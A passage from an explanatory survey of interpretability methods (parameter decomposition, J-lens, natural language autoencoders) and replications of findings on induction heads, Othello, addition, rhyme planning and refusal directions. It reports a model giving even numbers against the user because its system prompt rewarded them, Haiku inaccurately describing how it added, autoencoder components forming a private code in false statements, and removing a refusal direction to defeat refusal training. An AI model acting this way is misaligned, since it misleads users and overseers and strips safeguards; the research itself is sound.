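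However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori in which the circuits were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model's computation. Drori therefore warns against judging the method only by how small a circuit can be for a given loss. The method also requires training a new model, so it can't directly explain an existing one.

### Splitting a trained model's weights

Parameter decomposition takes an existing model and splits its weights into simpler parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a version called VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix W as

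W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the input with its vector v and multiplies its vector u by the result. Δ is a small remainder. Unlike the parts of a transcoder, the subcomponents and Δ add up exactly to the original weights. A matrix may have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the subcomponents can in principle separate mechanisms that share the same dimensions.

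The method also trains a network that gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for every token. During training, VPD multiplies the subcomponent by a number between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is therefore always kept in full, while one with an importance of 0 must be removable, wholly or in part, with little effect on the output. Other loss terms penalize high importances and subcomponents that are needed too often.

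VPD treats subcomponents as unimportant only if removing any combination of them leaves the output unchanged. Suppose two subcomponents add 2 and −2 to a logit. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the logit by 2, so both count as important. Testing every combination would take too many runs, so VPD tests random combinations along with ones it optimizes to disrupt the output as much as possible. This search makes training take more compute.

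The model ended up with 9,972 active subcomponents and needed an average of 205 per token. Many were easy to interpret, and some spanned several attention heads, a structure that transcoders for MLPs can't capture. The researchers also used the subcomponents to manually edit how the model predicts emoticons.

The reconstruction is less impressive. The original model had a loss of 2.71. Using every subcomponent without the remainder raised the loss to 2.72. Random partial removals raised it to 2.84, which the original had reached after 27% of its training. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, which the original had reached after 12%. A small rise in loss can therefore represent a large amount of training. A 2.9% rise, as in Goodfire's neuron result, would take this model's loss to about 2.79, which the original reached somewhere between 27% and 82%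 of the way through training, though the numbers would differ for a 35-billion-parameter model.

Replacing all the MLPs with VPD's version damaged predictions less than replacing them with equally sparse transcoders. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the training objectives, VPD lost its clear lead, although it performed better than the transcoders on an objective it had not trained on.

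VPD also failed under stronger attempts to break it. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging removals of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the output's divergence from the original model's was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, compared with 67 for a model with all its weight matrices set to zero. Some of these subcomponents therefore matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but they don't consider their decomposition robust at 160 steps.

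Linsefors's fourth reason is based on the number of subcomponents. The model has 12,288 neurons and 9,972 active subcomponents across all its attention and MLP matrices, so there is no sign of more mechanisms than neurons. Linsefors also co-authored the VPD paper, so this is not independent support. The count may also be too low, because the decomposition loses much of the model's performance and could be missing rare mechanisms. In some decompositions, Bushnaq and colleagues also saw signs that a single subcomponent performed two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative.

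## Describing activations in words

Probes, latents and attribution graphs produce numbers or example texts that someone has to interpret. Other tools turn an activation directly into words. Some produce a list of single tokens, and others produce whole paragraphs, which can express more but are harder to check.

### The logit lens

In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to activations from earlier layers:

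logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where h is the activation, norm is the model's final rescaling and W holds the model's stored vector for each token. The result is a ranking of the tokens that the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

The logit lens works only if earlier layers store information along the same directions as the last one. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the token vector for "spider" is (0, 1). An early layer stores "spider" as (1, 0), and a later layer adds the first number to the second, which gives (1, 1). Without the rescaling, the lens scores "spider" at 0 in the early layer, even though that layer already stores it.

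The tuned lens is an attempt to fix this. It uses a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. But this training rewards a map for predicting the answer early. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared the tuned lens with the logit lens on a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars as an intermediate step before answering "red". The logit lens produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until more than halfway through the model. The tuned lens gave "red" from about a third of the way through and never ranked "Mars" first.

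### The J-lens and the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, introduced an alternative in July 2026, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It measures how a small change to an activation would change the last layer's activations, averaged over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all tokens t and all t′ from t onward

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

In the two-number example, raising the first number by 1 raises both final numbers by 1, so J turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), and "spider" scores 1. Including later tokens lets the lens pick up words that the model may say later but not immediately. Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency to say a word from effects specific to one prompt.

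The J-lens gives every token a direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations that are positively weighted sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer became "6". On 50 similar prompts, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

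The J-lens comes from effects on output tokens, so its directions can be expected to affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also computed directions for the unstated step from differences between average activations, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, swapping the remainder worked on 6% of prompts, so most of its effect also seems to pass through the J-space.

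Other computations bypass the J-space. When the model was asked about a Spanish passage, exchanging "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the famous author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish after the same exchange. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on subjective experience, and Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't shown that Claude feels anything.

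### Replications of the J-lens

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Neel Nanda (2026) accepts that models keep intermediate results in a shared space, but expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. One limitation is that its vocabulary contains only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related.

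Nanda's team repeated some of the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual and typo tests replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic tests did not, perhaps because of experimenter error or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the "France" direction might work in Qwen partly because it resembles the "Paris" direction. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against that explanation for Sonnet 4.5.

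A self-described beginner reported in *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. But the test measured how well each lens predicted upcoming tokens. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worst at predicting the next token, as expected of a lens that shows "spider" before the model answers "8". The post gives a useful warning that a lens can score well on such tests just by listing common tokens such as commas.

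### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher inserts an activation into the oracle's prompt and asks, for instance, what language the source text is in. Training examples need known answers. One dataset contains activations from conversations in which an instruction set the topic or the assistant's behavior, so the instruction contains the answer.

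This limits training to properties that researchers can already label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by ten percentage points. The oracles also produced made-up answers, such as an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks. Training on a single narrow dataset probably made both problems worse.

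An oracle's answer may also come from the question rather than the activation. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" only because that is a plausible reply. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion the usual objection to all such methods. A model trained to predict the text around an activation can answer by restating that text, which tells the researcher nothing new.

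### Training a natural language autoencoder

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation without being given a question about it. They resemble sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but use a written description instead of a list of latents.

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder token, whose embedding the researchers replace with the activation h. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training minimizes

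L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

and researchers report

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about the activations. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This usually brought the variance explained to 0.3–0.4.

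The next stage uses reinforcement learning, because ordinary training can't pass the error back through a choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write those with the smallest reconstruction error. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. This stage raised the variance explained to 0.6–0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

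The loss does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The final method uses a warm start and a penalty that helps keep the text readable.

### English prompts with Russian answers

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

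They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions kept mentioning the language of the eventual reply and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be inferring the user's native language from very weak cues.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They searched the data and found some. These examples are good evidence for the explanation and don't depend on any single description being accurate. Retraining the model without them would test the cause more directly.

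### Why descriptions contain false details

NLAs often invent details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a description that presents the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of a prompt that contained nothing like it. Another description included the false claim that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a real historical source.

A false detail can still help the reconstructor. Suppose an activation is (3, 1, 0), where the first number records how strongly a text concerns Korean royal history and the other two record which of two kings it mentions. The reconstructor might turn the vague but true description "a historical text" into (1, 0, 0), for a squared error of 2² + 1² = 5. It might turn a description that names the wrong king into (3, 0, 1), for an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Training would favor the false description, because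 the wrong name still conveys the right theme.

This fits the results of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted claims one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text hurt more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were false. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

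In a 2026 robustness test, independent researchers used Anthropic's code to train two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with different warm starts. One used ordinary summaries, and the other used summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. A second Claude model then judged how plausible the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were, given the text.

| Warm start | Variance explained after training | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims after |
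|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one was about ten times as likely to make a plausible claim. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary NLA less accurate, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed about the same. Reinforcement learning did remove useless additions. When the researchers ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

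The test used one small model and less data than Anthropic had. The false summaries also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on the part about the end of the text reached 0.67. That part may therefore account for most of the reconstruction. For Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, the same researchers report that 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for finer details. But that NLA explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either NLA in the table.

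### What reconstruction leaves open

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it correctly. The nickname "Tiny", for example, can identify a very tall man even though it describes him wrongly. Good reconstruction shows that an NLA's description contains enough information to identify the activation, but the description may still be wrong about what the activation does.

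In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much reconstruction depends on the specific claims in a description. A publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Dingeto replaced single claims with false ones, only about 2% of the 1,517 changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because a similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing whole descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but hiding their content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general theme.

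The verbalizer and reconstructor can also develop a private code, in which false statements carry information about the activation. Dingeto trained NLAs on synthetic texts whose content was known exactly, and in all five standard runs the reconstructor learned to rely on false statements. With a separately trained reconstructor, this reliance mostly disappeared, while reliance on true statements remained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But these tests could miss the kind of code Dingeto found, because rewording a false claim can leave its meaning intact.

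### Checks from outside the autoencoder

Comparing a description with the prompt exposes invented quotations, but it can't test a claim about what the model was working out. To test such claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. In one test, Opus 4.6 was told in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and it gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. A similar edit changed a planned rhyme about half the time. These results show that the edited content can influence the output, though the even-number behavior was fragile and did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

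Descriptions can also be checked on models with a known secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* used models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and described their activations with verbalizers trained only on the models from before that training. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers couldn't have copied the word from the text, but they might have guessed it from the hints. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead described the difference between the altered and original models' activations, and recovered the word for most of the models.

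Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested for facts that a model represents but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B about an author's native language or age group, or the period of a book. It answered more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the text itself, for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could infer far more from the text alone, so the advantage may be limited to weaker models. (Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper.)

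The descriptions were less successful at explaining why a model behaved as it did. In one test, a judge used them to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the method clearly helped. An activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Longer training also made the descriptions less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a math answer, even though reconstruction kept improving.

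Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding verifiably true ones during a short final stage of training. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The reward covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, so it may not make claims about the model's reasoning more accurate.

A separately trained probe can check a verbalizer's claims if researchers know in advance which content matters. Dingeto trained a small model, Pythia-160M, to keep chosen content easy to read from its activations. A probe then scored the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. When an adversary rewrote descriptions so that false ones reconstructed the activations well, the probe still reached 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51, close to chance. This check requires changing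 the model under study, and it covers only content chosen beforehand, whereas an NLA is most useful when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

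## Findings about language models, followed through their replications

Further tests narrowed the claims about the indirect-object circuit, truth directions and the location of facts. Such tests also narrowed the five claims below, which concern copying, board games, addition, rhyme and refusal.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If A was followed by B earlier and the current token is A, the head raises the score of B as the next token. To find B, it relies on a head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each position. For example, if the name "Dursley" has already appeared and its first token appears again, the induction head can help complete the name.

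The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are. Researchers therefore look for induction heads by giving a model the same string of random tokens twice. A head that had only memorized common word pairs would not help the model predict the second copy.

Elhage and colleagues described the mechanism in 2021 in small models without MLPs. The next year, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for it in 34 transformers at many points during training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed early, within a short period. In the same period the models suddenly got better at using earlier text, which the researchers measured as

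score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token.

If the loss is 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, the score is −0.4. A lower score means the extra context helps more. One-layer models showed the sudden improvement only after a change to their architecture let them form induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They had strong causal evidence only in small models without MLPs, and mostly correlations in larger ones. Later papers sometimes drop this distinction. For example, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) cites the study as finding that induction heads primarily drive in-context learning.

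The heads themselves are among the field's most reliable findings. Researchers found them in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study for features, circuits and sudden changes during training.

The contribution of induction heads to in-context learning is less certain, partly because the term covers both the fall in loss over a long text and learning a task from a few examples. Copying can explain the first, but it can't so easily explain how a model completes "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" with "small", which doesn't appear earlier in the prompt. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads in 12 models with the heads that produce function vectors, the directions that make a model perform a task. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads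 had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so induction may be a step toward the more general mechanism.

A 2024 study by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova seems to support the opposite conclusion. Disabling a small share of the induction heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B cut performance on abstract pattern tasks by up to about a third. But some heads are part of both mechanisms, so disabling induction heads can also remove part of the other mechanism.

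### Othello boards

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The training data contained neither the rules nor a picture of the board, yet the model almost always predicted legal moves. It could have memorized which moves tend to follow which, or it could have kept track of the pieces.

A non-linear probe recovered the state of each square with an error rate of about 2%, while linear probes were wrong on at least a fifth of squares. Because the non-linear probe might have worked out the board from the moves by itself, the team also changed the model's activations until the probe's output showed a board with one piece flipped. The model's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to it.

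Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed in 2023 that the representation was linear after all. As the Othello example near the start of this account mentioned, the labels had been wrong. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The piece's color, with 1 for black, is

c = m × t.

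Suppose a model stores m and t along separate directions. A linear probe for color would need a score αm + βt + γ that is positive for black pieces and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2γ, and so do the scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No such probe exists, because 2γ would have to be both positive and negative. A probe for m avoids this contradiction, and adding the resulting directions to the activations changed the model's moves about as reliably as the earlier, more complicated intervention.

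In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and T5, and found similar board features in all of them. Ma and Rui (2026) mention in *Where's the Plan?* that, similarly, one chess network's layers contain chess concepts and another network looks ahead to later moves.

A model could represent the board without having learned the rules in any general form. A 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, by a group that included Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, found many neurons that each handle a local case, such as a move on one particular square when certain neighbors are occupied. The group called this a "bag of heuristics". A general procedure would treat every line of squares alike, flipping any of the opponent's pieces that the new piece traps. The result is compatible with the earlier findings, because many local rules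 can jointly keep an accurate board up to date, but it makes errors more likely on unusual boards that few of the rules cover.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues raised a different doubt in 2025, after further training an Othello model to output whole boards. The model's incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. Its original training had rewarded only legal moves, and that seems to have made the distinctions that affect legal moves more accessible than others. This doesn't contradict the probe results, because probes can detect information that is hard to reuse for a new task.

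These findings all come from models trained on one game with a few dozen squares. They show that learning to predict the next token can produce an internal model of a situation, but they don't establish whether a chatbot keeps a comparable model of a kitchen or a court case.

### Addition

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the 10,000 possible sums right. Their activations for a number a turned out to be close to

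C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

where C is a fitted matrix. Each period T places the number on a circle. With T = 10, numbers that end in the same digit share a position. The first entry grows steadily with a, which stretches the circles into a helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, a method called the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, on the circle with T = 10, the 6 in 36 is at 216 degrees and the 9 in 59 is at 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. The other circles and the straight line supply the rest of the answer.

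In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for both numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into scores for the possible answers. Patching only 17 of the model's 448 heads had 80% of the effect of patching them all.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and patched in various substitutes for the correct number's activation. They measured how much each patch raised the logit of the correct answer at the best layer.

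| What they patched in | Rise in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Helix fit (nine terms) | 7.21 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial fit | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. But the original helix did worse than principal components on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so these activations contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

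Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had studied the same three models in 2024 and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the models use many rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. In their account, individual neurons implement these rules, for instance by responding when the result falls within a certain range, and many of the rules together favor the right answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92. A second path used a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promoted answers ending in 5. Together, the two paths gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described carrying the 1, which isn't what the graph shows.

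The latent for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of publication is 36 plus the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, so the year of publication ends in 5. Replacing the latent with one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a neuron reads the helix for the sum s and computes

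ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9).

If s ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the neuron's output is 0.1. If s ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is 0.81 and the output is 0. The output is also 0 for every other last digit. It is correct to call the neuron a rule of thumb for sums ending in 5, based on when it is active, and also correct to call it part of the Clock, based on its input.

There is a real disagreement about how the MLPs get from two numbers to their sum. The formula

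cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

would work for every pair of numbers, while a lookup table needs separate entries for 6 + 9, 7 + 9 and so on. Finding the helix for the sum after layer 18 doesn't settle this, because a table could write its answers in the same form. The graphs for Haiku don't settle it either, since sparse latents can make a smooth rotation look like a list of cases. Small networks suggest that there may not be one answer. One-layer transformers trained on addition with wraparound, as on a clock face, sometimes learn the Clock and sometimes a different method that researchers named the Pizza.

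### Planning a rhyme

When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model could produce such a line. It could improvise, writing one word at a time and choosing a rhyme only when it reaches the end, or it could plan, selecting "rabbit" in advance and writing a line that leads to it.

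Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of planning. Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents changed words in the middle of the line as well as the rhyme. Steering changed the last word only when applied at the newline. In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word at the newline made the line end with that word 70% of the time. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

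In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot example on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The NLA's description of the newline activation mentioned a line ending in "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then steered the model with the difference between the activations reconstructed from the two descriptions. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

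They also tried replacing the newline activation with the reconstruction of the edited description. This had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse", provided the NLA came from the layer where the original study had located the plan. This strengthens the original claim about Haiku, because a quite different method found the plan at the same layer. The evidence for Opus 4.6 is weaker. The researchers suggest that its plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

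Outsiders cannot repeat either experiment, because Anthropic doesn't release the models' weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) therefore tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for first lines with another, and added the difference at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in every model.

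That result alone is poor evidence of planning. The last word determines the rhyme, so a model that improvises would also respond to a change there. A better test was to delete the first line and the final word of the second, then have the model fill in the missing word. All the models chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words in the second line had led toward it. Steering at the newline, as in the Haiku experiment, had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

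Ma and Rui reached much the same conclusion by patching. They took pairs of first lines with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one in "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other at every layer. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the other first line.

| Model | Patched at the last word (%) | Patched at the newline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
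| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

In Gemma 3 27B, control of the rhyme passes from the last word to the newline around layer 30, and five attention heads account for most of this shift. Linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the newline in the largest model of each of the three families, but Qwen and Llama don't seem to use this information. The patching results rest on only five pairs of lines, but the difference between 67% and 2% is too large for the small sample to matter much.

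Size doesn't fully explain the effect at the newline, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model shows it and the 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't. Within the Qwen3 family, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found that simple planning improves with size. In its easiest test, models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word is "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. Latents for "accountant" were active before the article, and removing them made "an" less likely.

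Couplets were harder for the same models. They stored the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line and retrieved it near the end of the second. Steering these latents in the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it did not make that rhyme more likely. This appears to conflict with Maar and colleagues, who found such preparation in every model, including Qwen3, but the tests differed. Maar and colleagues compared the rhyme rate with chance, while the Qwen3 study compared steered lines with unsteered ones and kept steering as the model chose the last word. The steering may have pushed the model toward the new rhyme so strongly that the preceding words had little effect.

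*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports the most thorough negative result, from tests on four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering at the newline strongly affected the first word of the new line instead of the rhyme word. In one Gemma 2 2B experiment, the injected word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end did not follow it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

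Those tests used transcoder latents, so the right latents might have been missing. Jacopin therefore also replaced the newline's whole activation, at every layer, with one from a poem identical except for the rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be chance. The test would have detected a rate of 1.4%. It covered only Gemma 2 2B, because the Llama model rhymed too rarely in that format.

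Jacopin calls this a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right. Ma and Rui also found nothing at the newline in the smaller Gemma 3 models. The finding that some models prepare a rhyme before they write the line has held up. Some do this at the newline, but there is no good evidence that most do.

### Refusal

Chat models refuse some requests, such as those for help with violence. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the model's activations controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found the direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

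Few claims in the field started with such broad evidence. In several model families, removing the direction suppressed refusals and adding it induced them. The result showed that refusal training gives little protection once someone has a model's weights. Other researchers adopted the averaging method, including Maar and colleagues, who used it to study rhymes.

The claim that refusal depends on a single direction has weaker support. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions in the same model that could each control refusal, some of them largely independent of one another. This is consistent with the first result. Suppose a model refuses when x + y is above 1.5, and a harmful request sets both x and y to 1. Removing either one lowers the sum to 1 and stops the refusal. A researcher who finds that one direction controls refusal therefore can't conclude that no other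 direction does.

Also in 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. The original comparison had mixed the two, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in leading to a refusal. Some ways of getting around a model's refusals weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. The original direction can therefore be used to reliably change whether a model refuses, but it only partly explains how the model decides to.

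### Where the five claims stand

| Claim | Scope confirmed | Part revised |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads copy earlier patterns | Transformers of many sizes and families | Other heads matter more for learning a task from examples, especially in large models |
| Othello models represent the board | Several architectures trained on the game | The model stores "mine" and "theirs", not colors, and may update them with many local rules |
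| Models add by identifiable means | A number helix in three open models; rough estimates plus last digits in Claude 3.5 Haiku | It is unclear whether the central step is a rotation or a lookup table |
| Models plan rhymes ahead | Claude 3.5 Haiku and two Gemma models at the newline; partly Claude Opus 4.6 | Most open models tested rely on the rhyming word itself, and small ones show no plan at the newline |
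| Refusal follows a direction | 13 open chat models | Several directions can control refusal, and harmfulness has its own |

Most of these tests apply a similar method to another model. Researchers much less often retrain a language model with a new random seed to check whether the same mechanism forms. "The Clock and the Pizza" shows why this would be worthwhile.

Exact replications on comparable models are rare. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for the open transcoders and had to find latents another way, so any difference from the results on Haiku could come from the model, its size, the transcoder or the search method. There are almost no independent tests of closed models.

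Even the tests on open models are not all independent of the Haiku study. Emmanuel Ameisen is an author of the Haiku study, the Opus 4.6 repeat and the Qwen3 study, and Callum McDougall worked on the Haiku study and the test of 23 open models. The two studies with no such overlap, one by Ma and Rui and one by Jacopin, found the least planning at the newline.

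## Steering and auditing models before release

Many of the experiments described so far tested whether a model uses a direction by adding it to the model's activations. This technique, called steering, can also change a model's behavior without retraining the model or rewriting its prompt. Developers have started to use steering, along with tools that read activations, to audit models before release.

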